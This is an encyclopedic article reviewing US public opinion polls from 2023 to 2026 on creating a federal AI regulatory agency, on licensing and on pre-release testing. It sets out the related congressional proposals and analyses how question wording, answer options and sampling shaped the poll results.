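# Public opinion polling on creating a US federal agency to regulate AI

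## The proposed agency and what Americans say about regulating AI in general

The United States has no federal agency dedicated to regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2023, several members of Congress and the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have proposed creating one. Pollsters have since asked the public about the idea and about whether government should regulate AI at all. The term "federal AI agency" covers any national body with power to make or enforce rules for AI, whether it is new or built from an existing department. Most of the proposals would give the agency power to require licensing, pre-release testing, or both. Licensing would require companies to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. Pre-release testing would require systems to pass safety tests before the public can use them. A person can support licensing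 or testing without wanting a new agency, and can want AI regulated without supporting any of the three.

### What lawmakers proposed

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a federal agency to regulate AI in a New York Times essay of 23 January 2023, *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*. Lieu (2023) argued that Congress could not pass a separate law for each use of AI, since a single bill on police use of facial recognition had taken more than two years to write. An agency, he argued, would move faster, employ experts and be able to reverse its own mistakes. His precedent was the Food and Drug Administration, which Congress set up to regulate drugs although nobody fully understood how they act on millions of different bodies. Lieu conceded that Congress would not approve a full agency, so he planned to begin with a nonpartisan commission that would recommend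 how to structure one and which kinds of AI it should cover, such as self-driving cars but perhaps not smart toasters. Monmouth University began polling within three days of the essay, and 55% of respondents backed an agency of this kind, according to The Hill's *78 percent say AI-written news articles would be a bad thing* (2023).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took up the idea before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He wanted a new agency to license and audit AI models, especially those with dangerous capabilities. IBM's privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, and the New York University professor Gary Marcus also testified at the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Fortune (2025) described Altman's testimony to senators two years later as "worlds away" from the first, as he praised American entrepreneurship and urged Congress to keep doing what had worked.

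Two days after the 2023 hearing, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. Bennet had first introduced it in 2022, and Axios (2023) noted that the new version dealt more explicitly with AI. The bill would create a five-member commission that could hold hearings and pursue investigations. Sen. Bennet's office (2024) argued for a new body because the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department lack the expert staff for sustained regulation and tend to act only after harm has occurred. The bill mainly concerns digital platforms, with AI as one part of it.

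The most detailed proposal came in September 2023 from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), reproduced in the document archive AGORA, would require companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to keep the industry from capturing it.

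### What exists at the end of 2026

None of this has become law. Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment and would penalise those who refuse. The tests would cover weaponisation and loss of control. MacKenzie writes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the Department of Energy would gather data under the bill to guide later federal oversight.

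The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). This officer would make rules under what the summary calls "narrow" authority, receive incident reports, and license the outside bodies that verify developers' work. This would be a federal AI agency in the broad sense, housed within an existing department. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

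A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most sweeping proposal. Their bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would have to approve advanced systems before deployment. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, also describes a pause in advanced AI development until the new regulator is running and has set clear rules. The bill would ban superintelligence, defined roughly as AI that matches or exceeds human ability across many domains or that could disempower humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

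The federal government reviews AI models before release only if companies volunteer them, and no regulator can block a release. Under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, companies may give federal agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Officials are to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process that measures a model's ability in cyber operations. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News'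 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Terms for reading the polls

For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from the whole population, for example by dialling random phone numbers. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, and the pollster weights their answers to resemble the population. Pollsters call both kinds "nationally representative", so readers cannot tell from that phrase which kind a poll used.

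The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling is likely to move a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result of *p*, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a thousand respondents and a result near 50%, that comes to about 3 percentage points. Real surveys often have somewhat larger margins because weighting makes some respondents count for more than others. Subgroups have larger margins still. A group a quarter the size of the sample has twice the margin, which matters whenever a pollster compares Republicans with Democrats. The margin covers only chance, not bias from a slanted question or from a panel whose members differ from everyone else in ways that weighting does not correct.

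A forced-choice question offers no "not sure" or neutral answer, so people without a view end up on one side or the other. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed. Results of 60% to 30% and 45% to 15% both give net support of 30 points, but only the first shows majority support.

### Regulation in general

Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters an early version of the question on 21–24 April 2023. Its two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, drew names at random from a voter file and had live interviewers phone them. Fox News (2023) reported that 76% "want" the federal government to regulate AI, but the underlying result is that about three-quarters think it is *important* for the government to do so. Calling regulation important is slightly easier than saying one wants it, since it commits the respondent to no particular rule or cost. Familiarity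 with AI made little difference, as 78% of those familiar with it called federal regulation important, compared with 73% of those who were not.

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox survey of 1,002 registered voters conducted on 15–18 May 2026. In it, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent. The total of 77% is close to the 76% from 2023, but the two questions were different. "Very urgent" is the stronger claim, so if anything the comparison suggests that opinion has hardened somewhat. The same voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. They had to choose between the two, and some of the 80% would presumably have said "both" if that had been an option.

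*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026, mostly online with a few by phone. Asked how much government had done to regulate AI, 65% said too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. This result is probably the best single piece of evidence that public support for more AI regulation in general is real, because respondents with no strong view could easily have chosen the middle answer. Even among the small group who expect AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said government had done too little, though 53% thought the amount was about right.

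Support is lower when the question uses stronger wording. When political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked in April 2025 whether the government should *strictly* regulate AI, 58% agreed. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 56% worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity and only 22% thought it would improve the economy. In the Vanderbilt Unity Poll of 1,032 adults, conducted on 20–23 February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. General support therefore ranges from somewhat under 60% to nearly 80%, and the higher figures come from questions about importance and urgency.

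### The gap between the parties

Pollsters regularly describe support for AI regulation as bipartisan. Majorities in both parties favor regulation in all four surveys below, but the gap between the parties varies a good deal.

| Survey | What respondents endorsed | Democrats | Republicans | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | Democrats +12 |
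| Axios on the Vanderbilt poll, February 2026 | Regulating AI | 56% | 61% | Republicans +5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Democrats +24 |
| Balara on the Fox poll, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest over promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | Democrats +6 |

Vanderbilt's result differs from the others, but it is safest to read it as showing no clear party gap. The two parties are 5 points apart. Even if all 1,032 respondents belonged to a party and were split evenly, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points. Excluding independents makes the margin larger.

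Annenberg's 24-point partisan gap is far too large to be due to chance, and its interviews took place on the same days as Vanderbilt's, so events cannot explain the contrast between the two polls. Wording may explain a lot of it. Saying whether government "has done too little" partly means judging the government of the day, while saying whether one favours regulation does not. That government was Republican in early 2026, which gave Democrats an extra reason to rate it poorly. This explanation is a guess, and the Massachusetts poll is some evidence that it is incomplete, because Democrats still led by 12 points on a question that did not involve judging the administration's record.

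Eichen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that Democrats and Republicans are "of one mind", partly because party has no significant effect on the answer once they control for race, education, gender identity, income, age and ideology. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so controlling for ideology removes much of what distinguishes Republicans from Democrats. The unadjusted figures show majorities in both parties and a moderate gap between them, which is still unusual in American politics.

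### Wanting rules and trusting the rule-maker

The April 2023 Fox poll also found that only 39% of voters had a great deal of confidence or some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 59% had not much or none. Since 76% of voters in the same poll called regulation important, at least 35% must have thought it important while lacking confidence in the government to do it properly. Confidence was higher among voters familiar with AI (46%) than among those unfamiliar with it (33%), so the doubters were not mainly people who knew the technology well.

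Other pollsters have found the same reluctance, to varying degrees. Ipsos reported in June 2023 that 27% trusted the federal government to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% had a lot or some trust in the US to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or none.

These totals cannot show whether this trust depends on which party holds the White House. The Fox and Ipsos figures, collected within about two months of each other under the same president, differed by 12 points, which is more than the gap between Fox's figure and Pew's. Differences in wording are therefore large enough to hide any effect a change of president has on the total. The total could also stay the same if one party's trust rose while the other's fell. Detecting that would require asking the same question under both presidents and breaking down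 the results by party.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, while 22% in each party said about the same. The 65-point gap between the parties on "better" was the narrowest of the eight, but it was still nearly three times the gap on whether government has done too little. The question compares two politicians and doesn't mention an agency, so it is indirect evidence, but it suggests that Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about who regulates AI than about whether anyone should.

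Americans are also unsure which institution should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox poll that asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee it. Some 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Congress and the president together therefore drew about 35%. Eight in ten voters in the same poll preferred careful development to racing to stay ahead of countries like China. In Fox's May 2026 poll, which did not make voters choose a single overseer, 51% gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility for regulation, 54% gave it to the industry and 39% to the states. When Annenberg asked people to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead.

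## Polls that asked directly about a federal agency, licences and testing

In most polls that named a regulator, a majority of respondents supported it. Support ranged from 44% for a council that could only give advice to about 80% for an agency with enforcement powers. Opposition ranged from 14% to 41%, and much of that variation probably comes from the question wording and answer options.

Monmouth University Polling Institute asked first, in January 2023. Its interviewers compared the proposed agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Lieu had just done. In April, a poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and *Artificial Intelligence in America* (2023), by the public affairs firm Global Strategy Group, made the same comparison. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, records polls by Public First, a research firm,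 Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, and the market research company Ipsos. In July 2023, YouGov put the question to voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours caution, which released the results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, followed in September.

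The later polls are harder to compare with these. Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) covered only an advisory council that could not make or enforce rules. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, reported that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured an agency. That article was based on *Common Ground 2026* (2026), a survey of adults, not just voters, by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported a further result, produced in October 2026 by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies (CAPS) and the Harris polling firms.

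| Poll | Sample | Wording | Answers offered | For–against (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, January 2023 | 805 adults, phone, probability sample | "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence", as the FDA does drugs and medical devices | Favour, oppose; "don't know" only if volunteered | 55–41 | 4 |
| Public First, March 2023 (from AI Impacts) | 2,052 people, online | "Creating a new government regulatory agency" similar to the FDA for new AI models | Good idea, bad idea | 50–23 | 27 |
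| Data for Progress, March and September 2023 (from AI Impacts) | 1,194 and 1,191 likely voters, online | "Creating a dedicated federal agency to regulate AI", after a short description | Support, oppose | 62–27 both times | 11 |
| Global Strategy Group, April 2023 | 1,000 registered voters, online | Almost identical to Monmouth's | Two degrees of support, two of opposition, "don't know" | 52–27 | 21 |
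| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults, online | Whether AI "should be regulated by a federal agency", similarly to the FDA | Yes, no, "don't know" | 70–21 | 9 |
| Ipsos, April 2023 (from AI Impacts) | 1,120 people, online | "Establishment of an oversight body specifically dedicated to AI" | Support, oppose | 69–18 | 13 |
| AIPI and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters, online | A federal agency regulating the use of AI | Support, oppose, not sure | 56–14 | 30 |
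| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2023 | 1,006 adults | "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" | Support or oppose only | 62–38 | 0 |
| Cicero Institute, February 2025 | 1,170 likely voters, phone and online | "creating an independent government council to advise elected leaders" on AI law | Support, oppose, unsure | 44–18 | 37 |
| Program for Public Consultation, national, February 2026 | 2,509 adults, opt-in panels | A new federal agency to monitor AI programs, define best practices and "enforce regulation" | – | 80 for | – |
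| Program for Public Consultation, battlegrounds, May–June 2026 | 19,564 adults, opt-in panels | Same as its national survey | – | 75–83 for, depending on the place | – |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, October 2026 (from MediaPost) | Voters | Regulation by a "bipartisan government agency" | – | 74 for | – |

The 2026 figures show the highest support for an agency, but they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The Program for Public Consultation informs respondents about a proposal before asking for their view. It also chose the policies for its battleground series because earlier surveys had consistently found majorities for them in both parties. The survey therefore tested whether this national agreement also holds in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. It held in all of them, with support of at least 75% overall and at least 66% among Republicans.

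If the Harvard CAPS/Harris question contained the word "bipartisan", some of the 74% who supported the agency may have been endorsing bipartisanship, which few people oppose, as much as the agency itself. In a July 2023 poll from the same series, which AI Impacts lists, 79% wanted more regulation and 21% wanted less. Those answers add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had to choose one or the other. If they also had to choose in 2026, about a quarter of voters opposed the agency.

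### The effect of a "not sure" option

Monmouth and AIPI found almost the same support for an agency, 55% and 56%, but opposition was 41% in Monmouth's poll and 14% in AIPI's. Net support was therefore 14 points in the first and 42 in the second. Monmouth's interviewers accepted "don't know" only from people who volunteered it, and 4% did. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that 30% were unsure in the AIPI poll.

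The difference between the two polls is unlikely to come only from undecided respondents having to pick a side in Monmouth's. If the 30% who were unsure in AIPI's poll had divided evenly, the result would have been 71% to 29%, and net support would still have been 42 points. Matching Monmouth's 41% opposed would have required 27 of those 30 points to go to the opposition, so nearly everyone who was unsure would have had to lean against the agency. Other differences probably contributed. Monmouth phoned adults and mentioned the FDA, while YouGov questioned voters online and did not mention it.

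Global Strategy Group's poll is a closer comparison because its question was nearly identical to Monmouth's but used "support" instead of "favor". It also put "don't know" in the middle of the answer scale, and 21% chose it. Support was 3 points lower than in Monmouth's poll, and opposition was 14 points lower. The two polls have margins of error of 5.7 and 3.1 points, so the margin for a difference between them is √(5.7² + 3.1²), or about 6.5 points. The difference in opposition is therefore too large to put down to chance, but the difference in support is not. This was not an experiment, because Global Strategy Group surveyed registered voters online, almost three months later. Still, a good part of the 41% who opposed the agency in Monmouth's poll probably held their view loosely. In the Global Strategy Group poll, 26% strongly supported the agency and 13% strongly opposed it.

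The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator offered no third answer, so its 38% opposed must include people who would have said "not sure" to YouGov. Counting only respondents who took a side makes the polls easier to compare. On that measure, support is 57% for Monmouth, 62% for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 66% for Global Strategy Group, 68% for Public First, 70% for Data for Progress, 77% for Rethink Priorities, 79% for Ipsos and 80% for AIPI. This calculation assumes that undecided people would split as the others did, which may well be false. The results still differ by up to 23 points, so the answer options cannot fully explain the differences between the polls.

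The Cicero Institute's poll asked about an advisory council, which is the mildest proposal in the table and drew the least support, with 37% unsure. Yet 57% of the same respondents wanted more regulation and only 7% wanted less. Perhaps people who want rules see little use in a council that can only recommend them, or perhaps the question included too little information for them to form a view.

### Why two questions about the FDA differ by 15 points

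Monmouth and Rethink Priorities both compared the agency to the FDA. Monmouth found 55% support and Rethink Priorities found 70%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since Monmouth's margin of error is 5.7 points and Rethink Priorities' sample was three times as large.

The switch from phone to online polling is the most obvious possible cause. Rethink recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. To correct for who signs up, it used multilevel regression and poststratification. This method first estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education, party and state. It then predicts an answer for each combination of traits and weights the predictions by how many American adults have that combination. This can correct for traits that the researchers measured, but not for other differences between Prolific users and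 American adults. Rethink checked one such difference, how often people use the internet, and found that weighting for it made little difference to the results.

The two groups gave very different answers about AI itself. In Rethink's poll, 48% expected more good than harm from AI, against 9% in Monmouth's. Some of that gap may also be due to wording, because Monmouth had described AI as computers able "to think for themselves" and Rethink offered finer gradations of good and harm. Within Rethink's data, people who expected more good than harm were more likely to reject FDA-style regulation. Rethink's more optimistic sample should therefore have shown less support for the agency than Monmouth's, but it showed 15 points more.

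Question wording looks like the better explanation. Monmouth asked people whether they favoured having an agency regulate AI, which puts the agency first. Rethink asked whether AI should be regulated "by a federal agency" and mentioned the FDA only in parentheses. Someone who wants AI regulated but has no opinion about agencies can easily answer yes to Rethink's question. A yes-or-no format may also draw yes answers from people who tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes.

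Global Strategy Group's poll supports this reading. It was conducted online in the same month as Rethink's but used Monmouth's phrasing, and it found 52% support. Public First's March poll, also online and also with an FDA comparison, found 50%. Polling online is therefore not enough to raise support to 70%. The events of that spring, such as the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, were not enough either, since Global Strategy Group's respondents had lived through them too. Some peculiarity of the Prolific sample could still explain part of the difference. Asking random halves of one sample Monmouth's question and Rethink's would separate the effect of the wording from that of the sample.

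It is less clear whether mentioning the FDA raises or lowers support. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator left it out and found 62% in favour, 7 points more than Monmouth. The combined margin of error is also about 7 points, so the comparison is weak evidence of any effect.

### Support for rules and support for an agency

Specific rules often get somewhat more support than a body to enforce them. In the April 2023 Ipsos poll, 74% supported and 12% opposed "requiring AI developers to obtain licenses or certifications", while 69% supported and 18% opposed an oversight body. Requiring companies to disclose information about their AI systems had 77% support and 12% opposition. But a rule on what data AI can train on had 66% support, slightly less than the oversight body.

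The Ipsos wording on licences describes a weaker requirement than the proposals in Congress. A certification may be no more than a professional credential, whereas companies would need the licence in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework to develop certain models. It is also unclear how much government involvement respondents had in mind. Only 38% of them wanted government to have a major role in overseeing AI, and 49% wanted a minor one, so at least 31% must have supported the oversight body without wanting a major role for government.

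AIPI's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* reports that, in its July 2023 survey, 64% supported and 13% opposed a stricter policy under which developers of advanced models would need a licence, the models would have to undergo safety evaluations and independent experts would audit them. Requiring proof of safety before release had 65% support and 11% opposition. Both had more support than an agency, which 56% supported and 14% opposed, but the results aren't directly comparable. According to AI Impacts, respondents read brief arguments before the questions about these rules, but it mentions none before the agency question. Opposition was only slightly lower for the rules, so most of the extra support corresponds to a smaller undecided group, as one would expect if the arguments helped unsure people decide. The first policy also combines three requirements, so the 64% doesn't show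 how many people would support a licence alone.

Polls also found majority support for testing AI systems before release. In another Ipsos survey, in July 2023, 77% supported AI companies' commitments to test the security of their systems before releasing them. The companies had made these commitments voluntarily to the White House, and 71% agreed that Congress should make them legal requirements, while 16% disagreed. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review.

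The Program for Public Consultation's 2026 national survey is an exception, with 80% supporting the agency, 78% wanting new AI programs that make critical decisions, such as those on loans or hiring, to pass a government test, and 74% wanting the government to be able to audit such programs already in use. Only proposals to label deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, audio or video) and to ban them in campaigns had more support than the agency. The survey's description of the agency listed several useful-sounding tasks, including trying to "anticipate potential problems", which may have made the agency as attractive as a rule. Overall, rules seem to have a real but small advantage over an agency, around 5 to 10 points, and its size depends on how fully the pollster describes each.

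Respondents did not favour every measure they were asked about, so these majorities reflect more than a habit of approval. Of the five policies that AI Impacts records from Public First's poll, the FDA-style agency was the only one that more people called a good idea than a bad one. A tax on the use of AI models was a good idea to 33% and a bad idea to 35%, and a ban on new AI research was a good idea to 24% and a bad idea to 48%. Ipsos respondents were split 40% to 41% on tax breaks for companies that use AI responsibly.

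### Party differences

| Poll | Democrats for (%) | Independents for (%) | Republicans for (%) | Gap between the parties (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, January 2023 | 70 | 56 | 36 | 34 |
| Global Strategy Group, April 2023 | 58 | 47 | 47 | 11 |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2023 | 76 | 59 | 54 | 22 |
| Cicero Institute, February 2025 (advisory council) | 45 | 44 | 44 | 1 |
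| Program for Public Consultation, national, February 2026 | 85 | – | 79 | 6 |

Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in every poll, though by only one point in the Cicero Institute's. Only Monmouth's poll found Republicans clearly against an agency. Global Strategy Group found Republicans in favour by 47% to 34%, and AIPI reported that they were in favour by two to one. In the March 2023 Data for Progress poll, net support was 63 points among Democrats and 18 among Republicans (Kacholia, *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*).

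Monmouth's 36% also rests on few interviews, since Republicans made up 27% of the weighted sample, or about 217 of the 805 respondents. The margin of error for the full sample, 5.7 points, already allows for weighting. Dividing it by √0.27 gives roughly 11 points for Republicans, which puts their true support between 25% and 47%. The top of that range matches the Global Strategy Group figure. The best estimate for early 2023 is probably that Republicans were divided, with a somewhat larger share of sceptics than among Democrats, rather than opposed by nearly two to one.

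Age patterns also differ between polls. Monmouth found 76% support among adults under 35 and just under half among those 35 and older. Global Strategy Group found slightly more support among voters aged 55 and over (54%) than among younger voters (50%).

Where the parties differ, they seem to differ over government more than AI. In Rethink's poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support FDA-style regulation, but party made no difference to support for a pause in AI research. Rethink suggests that people may have thought of the pause as something companies would impose on themselves. Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government’s Role in Regulating AI* breaks down the Ipsos question about government oversight by party. Among Democrats, 45% wanted a major role for government and 48% a minor one, which leaves about 7% who wanted none. Among Republicans, 31% wanted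 a major role and 53% a minor one, which leaves about 16%.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's poll shows how sensitive Republicans are to the argument that government is already too big. Among Republicans, 65% favoured a dedicated team of government AI experts, but only 44% still preferred government experts after hearing that argument for using private contractors instead. Democratic support barely moved, from 86% to 82%. The poll did not test the argument against an agency, but a campaign against one would surely use it.

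### Change over time

Republican support rose from 36% in Monmouth's January 2023 poll to 54% in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's September poll. If Republicans made up a similar share of both samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the 18-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the second poll dropped the FDA comparison and came from a different pollster, and either change could account for much of the rise. Democratic support went from 70% to 76%, well within the margin of error. AI Impacts warns against such comparisons because surveys that ask similar questions differ in population, method, context and phrasing.

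Data for Progress is the only pollster in the table that published a repeat of its own 2023 question, and it found no change. Support led opposition by 62% to 27% in both March and September, although Altman had called for a licensing agency in Senate testimony between the two polls. With about 1,200 respondents each, the polls would probably have detected a change of more than 4 points. They could easily have missed a smaller change, or a rise in one party offset by a fall in the other.

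People's experience of AI had changed a lot by 2026. In March 2023, 55% of Data for Progress's respondents had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT, so many early answers about an agency came from people with little experience of the technology. The closest thing to a later repeat is a Program for Public Consultation survey that found 80% support for an agency, a modest rise from 74% in an earlier University of Maryland survey.

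## Surveys that presented arguments or trade-offs before asking

In AIPI's 2023 poll, 30% of respondents were unsure about a federal AI agency, which suggests that many people have no settled view and may be guessing when asked a bare question. Some researchers therefore brief respondents and show them arguments from both sides before asking for a decision. Others make respondents choose between competing aims, such as safety and innovation, or mention a downside in the question. These methods encourage people to think before answering, but they also give the researcher more ways to influence the answer.

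### The University of Maryland's 2024 survey

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters online from 16 to 23 February 2024, using an opt-in panel. In what the programme calls a policymaking simulation, respondents read a briefing, judged arguments for and against each policy and then made a recommendation, much as a legislator would (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text, and the programme revised it in response.

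The briefing began with the benefits of AI, including earlier detection of tumours and several trillion dollars of economic growth. It then covered errors, bias, faked videos and theft of private data. Respondents also read that some experts fear AI could escape human control and that others think this fear is exaggerated. It ended with the idea of "preventative" regulation, using the testing of new drugs as an example. Monmouth's respondents had been given much the same comparison in 2023.

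The first proposal would require some AI programs to pass a test, run by the government or an outside body it had verified, before going into general use. It covered programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance cover for medical treatment. This is narrower than the licensing in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would also cover powerful general-purpose models whatever their use.

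Respondents then judged five arguments for pre-release testing and five against, in alternating order. The Program for Public Consultation used the same ten arguments in its 2025 survey. The percentages below come from the two questionnaires, *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Argument | Side | Convincing, 2024 (%) | Convincing, 2025 (%) |
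|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | For | 86 | 83 |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | For | 84 | 84 |
| AI errors have already done irreversible harm | For | 87 | 84 |
| Companies have used AI to harm their own customers | For | 87 | 82 |
| Many AI programs are biased | For | 81 | 77 |
| Acting before there is clear evidence of a problem will hurt innovation | Against | 51 | 60 |
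| The private sector can move faster than government | Against | 59 | 64 |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | Against | 56 | 62 |
| Companies have their own reasons to fix problems | Against | 49 | 59 |
| Federal officials would gain too much power over AI | Against | 66 | 69 |

In 2024, 81% favoured pre-release testing after considering the arguments, including 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. Since 66% had found the argument about federal power convincing, at least 47% must have done so and still favoured testing. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal 6 or higher, so at least one respondent in ten favoured a policy they had rated no better than tolerable. The survey also asked about audits of AI programs already in use, without presenting further arguments, and 77% favoured them.

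The survey asked about the agency only after questions about testing, audits, training data and deepfakes. Respondents read that various federal agencies were already dealing with AI problems in their own fields. The new agency would have the same tasks as in the programme's 2026 question, from monitoring AI programs to enforcing regulations. The programme took the idea from Senator Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act. Its description did not give the agency power to license companies.

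The main argument for the agency was that existing bodies each react to problems in one area, so some problems are missed. The programme found that 85% of respondents considered this convincing, including 83% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats. Kull and colleagues report that smaller majorities found the arguments against an agency convincing. After evaluating the arguments, 74% favoured creating the agency, including 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Support ranged from 71% in the most Republican congressional districts to 75% in the most Democratic ones.

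This is good evidence that support for an agency can survive opposing arguments, but weaker evidence that information raises support. The 68% figure is nearly double the Republican figure in Monmouth's poll, but every respondent received the briefing, so there is no comparison group that answered without it. Respondents had also just spent most of a long survey thinking about the harms of AI, which may have made an agency seem more necessary.

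### The 2025 and 2026 follow-ups

The programme surveyed 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025, shortly after the White House published an AI Action Plan opposing regulation. It repeated the questions on testing and audits, but not the agency question. The results were nearly the same as in 2024, with 79% favouring government tests for AI that makes decisions with significant effects on people and 78% favouring audits.

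The share of respondents who found the argument that regulation harms innovation convincing rose from 51% to 60%, though only 20% found it very convincing. The argument also included other claims, such as that companies would pass the cost of regulation on to consumers, so the 60% does not measure concern about innovation alone. At least 39% of respondents found the argument convincing and still favoured testing. Steven Kull, director of the Program for Public Consultation, concludes in its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Americans are wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

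Total support for pre-release testing held steady, but it rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats. If each party made up about 40% of both samples, the margin of error on these changes is roughly 5 points, so they are probably not due to chance alone. Donald Trump had become president between the two surveys, and people may be more willing to let the government test AI when their own party runs it. But the programme had also switched panels and moved from registered voters to all adults. And in February 2026, with Trump still president, support was again higher among Democrats (82%) than Republicans (78%).

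The questionnaire for that 2026 survey, Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described each proposal briefly and presented no arguments about it. Support for an agency was 80%, 6 points higher than in 2024, when the survey presented arguments first. Support for testing and audits was slightly lower without arguments than with them (78% for testing, compared with 81% and 79%, and 74% for audits, compared with 77% and 78%). These results do not fit the explanation that the arguments had reduced support for an agency in 2024. The 2026 question also left out the reminder that existing agencies already deal with AI, and this omission may have made a new agency look more useful.

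### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Respondents in the Maryland surveys could favour every proposal, whereas those in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) had to choose between proposals. The study used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a proposal at once and work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans.

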